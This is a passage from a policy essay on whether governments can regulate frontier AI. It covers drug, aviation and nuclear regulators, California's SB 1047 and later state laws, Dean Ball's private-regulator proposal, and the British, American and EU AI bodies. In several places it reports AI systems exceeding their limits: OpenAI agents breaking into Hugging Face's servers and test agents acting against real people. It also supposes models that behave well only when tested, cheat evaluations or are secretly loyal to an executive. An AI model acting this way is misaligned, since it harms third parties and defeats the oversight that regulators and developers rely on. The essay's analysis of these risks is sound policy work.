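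South Korea released tests after a quick review and checked their accuracy later (The Japan Times, 2020). In March the FDA went further with antibody tests, which detect past infections, and let companies sell them without review. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market, and some were poor. The FDA could order a bad test off the market, but it couldn't reverse the undetected spread of the virus during those weeks in February.

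An agency's ability to do its job can also decline. The FDA had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). That same month, the agency appeared to quietly pause a controversial programme of faster reviews (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

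### Aviation

Flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying in an airline accident or attack worldwide fell from 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Regulators deserve only part of the credit, since engines and navigation also improved and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. But independent investigation helped. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board establishes why an aircraft crashed and publishes recommendations, so every airline can learn from one airline's accident.

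The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has sometimes been too strict. In 1973 it banned civilian supersonic flight over land, no matter how quiet the aircraft was. A noise limit would have protected people on the ground and given manufacturers a reason to design quieter aircraft.

The FAA's worst recent failure came from leniency. The agency lets some of a manufacturer's employees certify parts of the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. On the 737 MAX, Boeing installed software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made this software much more powerful during development, and the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know didn't find out. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

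An international panel the FAA convened found that about 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work. Those employees also had their own careers to consider. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators obtained, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Still, delegating this work isn't always a mistake, because manufacturers' employees also did it during the decades when flying became much safer. Delegation fails when the regulator has too few experts to check the work, or when the employer can punish people for doing it honestly.

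The FAA also reacted slowly to the first crash. Its analysts estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later, after most of the world. Having several independent regulators helped because one could act when the manufacturer's government hesitated.

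### What the better regulators had

Aviation regulators get more feedback than nuclear or drug regulators. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and even near misses can reveal a problem before it kills anyone, but someone still has to act on the warnings. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that planes and helicopters had already come too close to each other near the same airport more than 15,000 times since late 2021.

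It takes a lot of experience to show that a rare disaster is rare. After *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. (At that rate, *n* successes in a row would have about a 5 percent chance of occurring.) The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims for less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years. Confirming that from experience alone would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, or more than three centuries for the roughly 94 American reactors. The NRC instead calculates the risk from the observed failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts.

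A superintelligence regulator would have neither a long safety record nor a reliable way to calculate a system's risk from its parts. Experience with weaker models helps prevent misuse and ordinary accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers without causing a catastrophe, and outsiders could investigate afterwards. But a much more capable system might behave well in tests because it recognised that it was being tested, and its first serious failure might leave nobody able to learn from it.

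Regulators also need clear measures of harm. Everyone can tell when an airliner has crashed, but the damage from the painkiller Vioxx became clear only after years of statistics. Some AI disasters, such as an engineered epidemic, would be obvious, although tracing them to a model could be hard. An AI model secretly loyal to a company's chief executive might do no visible harm until he used it. A regulator would have to rely on indirect measures such as test results, and developers could learn to satisfy these without making their systems safe.

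Independent expertise is the easiest of these advantages for a government to create, since it can hire experts and give them legal access to the companies' systems. The Boeing case suggests this access has to continue throughout development, because a system can become more dangerous after the regulator first examines it.

AI regulators should therefore handle the misuse of existing models better than loss of control over a superintelligence. This is a serious limitation, but it is a weak reason to leave developers unregulated. Although developers know their own systems better than officials do, they have no more experience with superintelligence and no clearer way to measure how close they are to disaster.

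### Why delay and irreversible accidents need different weights

Isakov and colleagues could weigh the harm from bad approvals against the harm from wrongful rejections because the FDA makes many decisions and survives its mistakes. It can withdraw a bad drug after approving it and learn from the error. The same method would be misleading for AI if it treated a permanent catastrophe as just another large loss.

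Suppose developers release 50 models one after another, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The chance of avoiding such a catastrophe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. If a regulator instead delayed every release by a month, people would lose about four years of progress, and many could die as a result. But most people would still be alive to enjoy the later benefits. The regulator could also shorten its reviews if they proved unnecessary, whereas it would be too late to correct a policy that had allowed the catastrophe.

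Delay isn't always the safer mistake. In February 2020, a few inaccurate Covid tests would have done much less lasting damage than the wait for accurate ones. People also died from coal pollution because utilities didn't build reactors, and those deaths are permanent. The NRC's critics are right to compare them with deaths from nuclear accidents, because even Chernobyl, the worst accident, left the rest of the world able to carry on. For superintelligence, the comparison has to include the possibility that nobody survives.

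Delay is also worth its drawbacks only if it reduces the danger, and it might not if careful developers waited while reckless ones carried on.

It would make sense to regulate AI systems according to how easily the harm they cause could be undone. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, so a quick release with checks afterwards, as with South Korea's tests, may be reasonable. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and it may be impossible to shut down a superintelligence. In those cases a regulator should demand good evidence of safety beforehand, as Kelsey did. But Kelsey knew what a good drug trial looked like, and nobody yet knows what would count as equivalent evidence for a superintelligence, so applying her standard today would in effect ban it.

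## California's SB 1047 and the laws designed to ask less of a regulator

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on catastrophic AI risks. Developers would test their own models and decide whether they were safe to release, without needing officials' approval, and the state could sue careless developers. Opponents still thought this expected too much of officials, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that take less expertise to enforce, and the policy writer Dean Ball has proposed giving most of the work to private regulators.

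### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also applied to anyone who spent more than $10 million on retraining a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the 10²⁶ threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model that existed in June 2024.

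Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, objected that the bill would soon cover many start-ups, because the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold each year. But the bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, a developer would reach both thresholds at once. If the price fell to 50 cents, a developer could use up to 2 × 10²⁶ operations before the bill applied. Cheaper computing would therefore have let small companies train larger models without coming under the law, and a start-up that could spend $100 million on computing power for one model would not be a small business.

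Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol, redacted where needed to protect trade secrets or public safety. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm" and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The bill also covered loss of control, by including harm on that scale from a model that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

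SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or from using one internally except to train and test it or to comply with the law. The limit on internal use was important because a company's most capable systems may be ones it never sells.

From 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly independent audit. They would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, including any in which a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face might well have qualified. The bill would also have barred retaliation against employees who warned the state about dangerous models, and required data centres to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

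If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, those limits were about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also sue for damages or ask a court to order the company to stop. The court would judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care by looking at the quality of its safety protocol, whether the company had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers.

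### How the state regulator shrank

The bill originally created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, inside California's Department of Technology. Developers could avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying to the Division, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) rightly objected that nobody could reliably predict this, and that a developer who certified it wrongly might face a perjury charge. In June the Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption and required every developer of a covered model to assess the model's risks.

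The same committee expanded the Division's power, letting it accredit the auditors whose approval developers would need from 2028 and change the computing threshold. The Division had to follow the scientific literature and accepted international standards, and it could not change the $100 million threshold, so Andreessen Horowitz was wrong to complain that nothing limited this discretion. The Division would still have had a lot of influence over which companies the law covered and how strictly auditors treated them.

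In August Wiener removed the Division from the bill. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Calvin on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, explains the changes. The existing Government Operations Agency would update the computing threshold, issue safety guidance and write binding rules for auditors. A Board of Frontier Models, enlarged from five members to nine, would have to approve what the agency wrote. The amendments also removed the threat of perjury charges and limited most penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Developers would only have to take "reasonable care", a standard courts already use in negligence cases, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.

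The new board would have more expertise, with seats for specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and its members could hold no financial interest in the companies they regulated. But it would have less protection against political pressure. Whoever appointed a member could dismiss them at any time, and the governor would appoint five of the nine, so a governor who disliked the board's decisions could remove a majority.

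### Could officials judge frontier models?

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, argued that AI safety was too young a science to support the bill. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that developers would have to consult official guidance that didn't exist yet, and that no standard test could confirm whether a model was able to cause a critical harm. Andreessen Horowitz added that auditors would have no agreed measures to apply.

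Anthropic (2024) made the most informed version of this complaint in a July letter, warning that state agencies might be wrong about what prevents catastrophes and had no experience building frontier models. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's safety policy, yet they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. If a company has this much trouble with its own policy, officials who write one for the whole industry will probably have more. But Anthropic also said in the letter that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, so it didn't conclude that the state should leave them alone.

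Anthropic proposed that the state punish companies for failures instead of prescribing precautions. Companies would write and publish their own safety protocols, and the state would step in before any harm occurred only if they failed to publish or follow one, lied about it or created an imminent danger. If a catastrophe happened and a poor protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic thought this should appeal to sceptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril".

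Most of the danger would fall on other people, though, and no company can pay out more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's expected liability is at most $500 million, so it has a financial reason to spend only a hundredth of what prevention would be worth to everyone. Liability works better for a cyberattack that does $600 million of damage than for an engineered pandemic, and it can't deter anyone from causing human extinction, because no court would be left to enforce it.

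In his reply to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener stressed that his bill required neither licensing nor approval before release. Developers would run the safety tests they had already promised in commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He also argued that legislators who wait for perfectly clear standards will never pass anything.

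Developers lack the science too, so that lack is a much stronger argument against detailed state rules than against requiring developers to test models and publish the results.

The amendments still left the state with the hard judgement of whether a risk had been "unreasonable". With the Division gone, a judge or jury would usually make that decision. They would at least have a specific dispute to settle and evidence from both sides, but they would know less about AI than the agency that critics had called unqualified.

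After the amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It still worried that badly written rules could distract auditors from the main dangers, and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred. In a further letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the added flexibility but still found substantial problems with the bill.

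The industry's reaction fits poorly with George Stigler's theory that regulation mainly serves established companies. Andreessen Horowitz reported pushback from nearly every major developer and investor, but under Stigler's theory the largest developers should have welcomed rules that burdened their rivals. Perhaps the largest developers disliked the liability more than they valued the protection, or perhaps a law that applied only to the most expensive models offered them little protection.

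### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of by the danger they posed. He wrote that small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. He did not argue that California's officials were incompetent.

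Newsom was right that size is a crude measure of danger. But if small models can be dangerous too, that is a reason to add rules for them, not evidence that the largest ones are safe. His preferred approach, regulating by actual risk, would also demand more of officials. Anyone can check how much computing power a company bought, but judging risk requires working out what a model can do and how people will use it. Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it.

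Newsom accepted that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that it might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. After the veto he convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, and in July he amended it to carry out their recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower" than SB 1047.

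### What the later laws leave to officials

SB 53 became law in September 2025. It keeps SB 1047's published safety frameworks and whistleblower protections but drops the audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. New York's similar RAISE Act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these companies.

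| Law | Main duties for developers | What officials must judge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Publish and follow a safety protocol; hire a yearly auditor; report incidents within 72 hours; release no unreasonably dangerous model | Whether the developer took reasonable care and whether the risk was unreasonable | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Whether the developer published its framework, followed it and told the truth | In force since January 2026 |
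| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Whether the developer published its framework and reported on time | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Duties similar to California's and New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | Whether the auditor was independent and did the work properly | Takes effect in January 2027; audits start in 2028 |

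An official can enforce a duty to publish without knowing how to evaluate a model. Checking whether the company does what it has published is harder, which is why the whistleblower protections matter so much. An employee who knows that managers skipped a promised test can tell the state, which would not learn this from the published documents.

These laws take little expertise to enforce, but they let a company comply by publishing a weak framework and following it perfectly. Anthropic raised this problem in its August letter, writing that transparency alone would leave companies facing only public disapproval and that the law should add stronger incentives. The RAISE Act's fines are a weak incentive. They reach $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company the law covers. SB 1047 would have allowed at least ten times as much for a violation that did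 harm.

Anthropic requested California's 15-day reporting deadline in 2024, arguing that a 72-hour one would distract the people dealing with an incident. That concern is reasonable, and SB 53 requires a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a company may not recognise the danger at once, and two weeks is a long time if AI agents are loose on other people's servers. A brief early notice followed by a full report would meet most of Anthropic's objection. Either deadline achieves little unless somebody in the state government can understand the report and act on it.

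Illinois's audits bring in expertise that the state doesn't have. They could also reveal whether a framework is any good, if auditors are allowed to criticise its content as well as check that the company followed it. The audits' usefulness will depend largely on access. METR's experience at Anthropic showed that even a cooperative company may remove the most informative evidence before the public sees it.

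### Ball's plan for private regulators

Ball opposed SB 1047 in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, where *California Senate Passes SB 1047* called the Senate's vote a "silly and sad milestone" and criticised the Frontier Model Division's wide scope. But he doesn't think AI companies should go unregulated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system in which private organisations would do most of a regulator's work.

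Ball's proposal builds on "regulatory markets", which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023. In their version, the government licenses several private regulators, and every company must choose one but can switch. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of overseeing companies, including with AI. Ball makes joining voluntary and offers companies a legal benefit for joining.

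Under his plan, a legislature would set up a commission to license private bodies that had technical expertise and were independent of the industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards, certify developers that met them and audit those developers every year. A certified developer would gain a "safe harbour" that prevented people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model from suing it for damages. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew its certificate.

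The safe harbour would not cover harm that a company caused by its own use of a model. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from a secure test and starts defrauding people, and he thinks the developer should probably be liable for that. OpenAI would therefore have had no protection for the Hugging Face break-in, even with a certificate.

Ball thinks ordinary lawsuits are a bad way to govern misuse. Nobody can sue the phone company because a fraudster made calls, and he expects AI to become just as basic to the economy. Lawsuits also tend to target whoever has the most money, and a single jury with no expertise could set the rules for a whole industry. Anthropic had already addressed the comparison with other technologies in July 2024, arguing that a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse. Anthropic's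 argument is more convincing for mass-casualty weapons than for everyday fraud, where Ball's is stronger because a developer can't always distinguish fraud from ordinary business correspondence.

Ball is less worried about AI companies capturing a government agency than about capture by lawyers, doctors, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens. They could, for example, press for a rule that a licensed professional must review anything an AI system produces in their field. A single agency with broad powers would give them all one place to lobby. He thinks elected legislators should settle such disputes in the open.

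Ball also argues that nobody can regulate AI well without using it, and that agencies adopt new technology slowly. He warns that Congress may not fund the work even when both parties support it. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China but is underfunded and has outdated computers. He adds that companies might not share sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them. Ball later sharply criticized the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and he had some reason to expect that governments would misuse their leverage.

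Ball does not list hiring among the problems peculiar to government. In a footnote, he grants that rigid pay scales and slow recruitment may make it harder for agencies to find experts, but he notes that the British and American AI safety institutes had by most accounts hired well. Their record weakens one of the most common arguments against regulators. The private bodies he proposes would have a hiring problem too, because many of the best candidates would come from AI companies and might still own shares in them. He suggests making these hires sell their shares, or limiting how many of a body's staff can come from the industry.

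### Who would check the private bodies?

The government commission would audit the private bodies and could cancel the licence of any that ignored violations. To do this, it would have to recognise a negligent audit, which takes some of the expertise that Ball doubts governments can use well. Its job would still be smaller than an ordinary regulator's, since it could compare several bodies' methods instead of designing its own. It would probably struggle most if every body used the same inadequate test, because comparing them wouldn't reveal the flaw.

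Developers would also have a reason to choose the most lenient body. Credit-rating agencies worked under a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis. They competed for business from the banks that paid for their ratings, and they gave top grades to mortgage investments that later collapsed. Ball hopes philanthropists will fund the private regulators, which would help. But he also wants the regulators to compete on cost, which suggests that developers would pay at least part of it.

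His main safeguard is collective punishment. If the commission cancelled a body's licence, all developers that relied on that body would lose their legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Careful companies would therefore avoid a body with a reputation for leniency.

A developer saves money overall by choosing a lenient body if *s > p × V*, where *s* is what it saves each year by doing so, *p* is the extra yearly chance that the body loses its licence, and *V* is what the developer would lose if that happened. With a saving of $20 million, a 2 percent chance and a loss of $500 million, the expected yearly loss is only $10 million, so the lenient body is the better financial choice. If losing protection would cost the developer $2 billion, the expected yearly loss rises to $40 million, and the stricter body is the better choice.

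*V* would be small if a company could quickly get a new certificate elsewhere and faced lawsuits only over future harm. *p* might also be small. If most of the handful of frontier developers used the same body, the commission could punish that body only by stripping protection from most of the industry at once. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct, but that restraint also makes the threat less believable. Letting the commission fine a body or suspend its right to take new customers would give it a way to respond to ordinary carelessness.

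A voluntary system also has trouble reaching the most reckless companies, which could stay out and accept the ordinary risk of lawsuits. That risk means little to a company with few assets. The safe harbour could also remove victims' right to sue after a very large disaster, when compensation matters most. Ball suggests that the protection could end, or become easier to challenge in court, once damage passed a threshold such as $500 million. That version seems clearly better, although it would give developers less reason to join.

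Ball designed the plan to prevent physical harm and loss of property, and he would forbid the commission from considering much else. The plan would therefore do more against misuse than against concentration of power. A private auditor might discover that a model was secretly loyal to a chief executive, but the prospect of lawsuits gives nobody much reason to look for this, because the leaders of a successful coup would control the courts.

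Parts of the idea have already been adopted. Illinois will require independent auditors, and the voluntary accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 also requires them. Neither gives developers the legal protection that Ball proposed in return.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

Ball would prefer a federal version of his plan, so that companies didn't face different rules in each state. Many opponents of state laws also object to differing rules, and some think the laws are unconstitutional. Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047 would burden commerce between states far more than it helped Californians, and that California had no authority over developers elsewhere. Wiener answered that the bill would apply only to companies doing business in California, but the firm had already pointed out that the text contained no such condition.

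Supporters of state laws reply that Congress rarely acts. Wiener wrote that Congress had passed no major technology law since computers used floppy disks, apart from its ban on TikTok. Anthropic agreed that national security risks might in theory be a federal matter, but doubted that Congress would deal with them in time.

Since 2025 Republicans in Washington have tried several times to block state AI laws without first agreeing on a federal replacement. In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium, adopting an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, who feared it would override protections for children and musicians. Maxwell Tabarrok's essay mocked the interest in country singers' royalties, but that interest helped preserve the states' power to pass safety laws.

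Later that year Republican leaders failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome could also lose some broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

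States kept legislating after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following summer. In early December 2026, California's law was still in force, and New York had opened registration for the developers its law will cover.

A single national standard would save companies some trouble, and if it were at least as strict as the state laws, the public would lose little. A moratorium on state laws with no national standard to replace them is much harder to defend, even for someone who thinks governments are inept. The surviving state laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and an inept government is least likely to get that kind of rule wrong. Conflicting state rules can be costly, but these laws overlap so much that a developer could comply with most of them by adopting one framework and meeting the shortest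 reporting deadline.

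## Whether governments can build expertise in AI

Governments have been hiring people to study the most capable AI models since 2023, so there is some direct evidence about whether officials can understand AI. Britain has built a skilled research body that can't order a developer to do anything. The United States started a similar one and then repeatedly disrupted it. The European Union has a regulator with strong legal powers but has held the most important ones for only a few months.

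### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute, since renamed, in 2023. By 2025 the institute had hired more than 100 technical staff, including senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its American counterpart gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

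Companies let the AI Security Institute test their most powerful models before release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. In later work, the institute compared models that anyone can download with those that companies keep on their own servers. At hacking, the best downloadable models matched private ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Legislators need to know this because it suggests how long they have, after a dangerous ability appears at a leading company, before anyone can download a model that has it.

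*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

The AI Security Institute has also had an accident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AI agents went beyond their task during a test and acted against real people. The institute then reported the incident, paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that same summer, so the accident shows that testing dangerous models is risky whoever does it, not that officials are clumsier than developers.

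This is good evidence against the claim that governments cannot recruit experts or keep up with AI, and it fits Ball's remark that the British and American institutes had hired well. But the AI Security Institute has no legal power over the companies it studies. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes practices that developers urgently need to adopt, but says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

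The institute's advice does reach the top of government. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter in which the institute told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) also includes the institute's caution that how far this will go is "highly uncertain". Burnham said that elected governments must shape AI's future, but according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The one bill in his announcement covers cyber security at essential services and data centres, not how companies develop models.

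Burnham's party, Labour, promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but had not passed any by the end of November 2026. Lack of expertise is a poor explanation, since the government employs some of the best AI evaluators in the world.

A better reason to keep the institute advisory is that companies may show more to researchers who can't punish them, and might stop cooperating if the institute became an enforcer. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. But companies that can withdraw their cooperation already have some hold over the institute, which may hesitate to publish a harsh report if it could lose access to the next model. One solution would be to require companies by law to provide access and give the power to punish them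 to another body, much as American air crash investigators establish what went wrong and leave the rules to the FAA.

### America's testing centre

The United States announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as Britain, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the centre's work isn't limited to superintelligence.

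The centre has never had the power to compel developers to cooperate. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their new models before and after release, and it still relies on voluntary agreements. It has done competent work, including research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations and an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026.

Politics has made that work much harder. In April 2026 the centre got a new director and lost him within days, according to ABC News. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In early November the centre still had no permanent leader.

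The centre had also stopped publishing its safety findings. In June, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials to ask about reports that it had been ordered to stop (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, later told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money and influence. Both could happen, but the centre would be of little use to the public if it published nothing, even with more funding.

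The centre's official purpose creates another conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says that the centre will evaluate risks to national security, but also guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure American dominance of international standards. The five areas of focus that the centre listed in March covered adoption, competition with China and security, and none mentioned loss of control (NIST, 2026). An official who has to promote an industry has a reason to play down its dangers. Congress recognised this problem in nuclear power and in 1974 split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted reactors and regulated them.

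Members of both parties have wanted a stronger centre. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The president's science adviser agreed that it would benefit from more resources. OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the centre. This is some evidence against the view that AI companies simply want weak overseers, though a company may lose little by supporting an evaluator that has no power over it. The advocacy group ARI asks Congress for "authority" as well as resources.

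The government's AI expertise is spread across agencies. The centre leads only unclassified evaluations, and the intelligence agencies have their own technical staff. In October a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, got 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Intelligence agencies are well suited to studying threats from hackers or foreign powers, but the public can't easily check their work, and a president who wanted to misuse AI would have a lot of influence over them.

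Two rich democracies therefore started similar bodies at the same time and got very different results. This counts against the idea that officials are bound to be ignorant about AI. But a government that spends two or three years building expertise can waste it in a few months, which gives some support to sceptics such as Tabarrok, whose main complaint is about politicians' incentives.

### The EU's AI Office and the AI Act

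The EU's AI Office comes closest to a full regulator of frontier AI. It belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many work on promoting AI or on other policies. It also buys outside expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model could pose a "systemic risk", they must also test it, reduce the risks they find, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold.

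A developer doesn't need the Office's approval to release a model, but it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which may be well before release. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

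The Office's most informative work so far is a code of practice that explains how developers can comply. Independent experts, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, wrote it after consulting about a thousand participants. Its safety chapter covers misuse and the less familiar danger of loss of control. The code came out in July 2025, about two months late and only weeks before the duties took effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to show in some other way that it complies with the law.

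The worst delays have been in another part of the Act, which covers "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. Companies need technical standards to know what these rules require, but Europe's standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for delivering them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. The start date for most uses would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and the date for AI built into products such as medical devices would move from August 2027 to as late as August 2028.

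People who think governments are inept can point out that the EU passed the AI Act, a long and complicated law, before anyone knew how to comply with much of it. Supporters of the Act suspect that enforcement was delayed more because of pressure from companies and the US government than because of the missing standards. A kinder reading is that waiting for the standards is sensible, since enforcing vague rules would mostly reward companies with good lawyers.

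Each reading is partly right. The legislators set overly optimistic deadlines, and many large companies did lobby for a pause. But committees of outside experts, many of them from industry, write the standards rather than officials, so this wasn't purely a failure of government. The episode is also better evidence about regulating thousands of everyday uses than about supervising a handful of frontier developers, whose duties took effect on schedule.

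There is little enforcement to judge yet. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission took about 13 months to investigate and fine Apple under another technology law, so four months with its new powers is too short to tell whether it will use them well. The hard test will come when the Office wants to withdraw a popular model and the US government objects.

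Most countries have less capacity than any of these three. The World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, examined 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and found that most were fairly well prepared in setting up institutions but weaker at evaluating models and checking compliance. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment relies on public information, so it may miss secret work and give credit for arrangements that exist mainly on paper. Still, it suggests that Britain's institute is unusual and that an international agreement would have to rely on many governments that have nothing like it.

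### How governments could lose the chance to act

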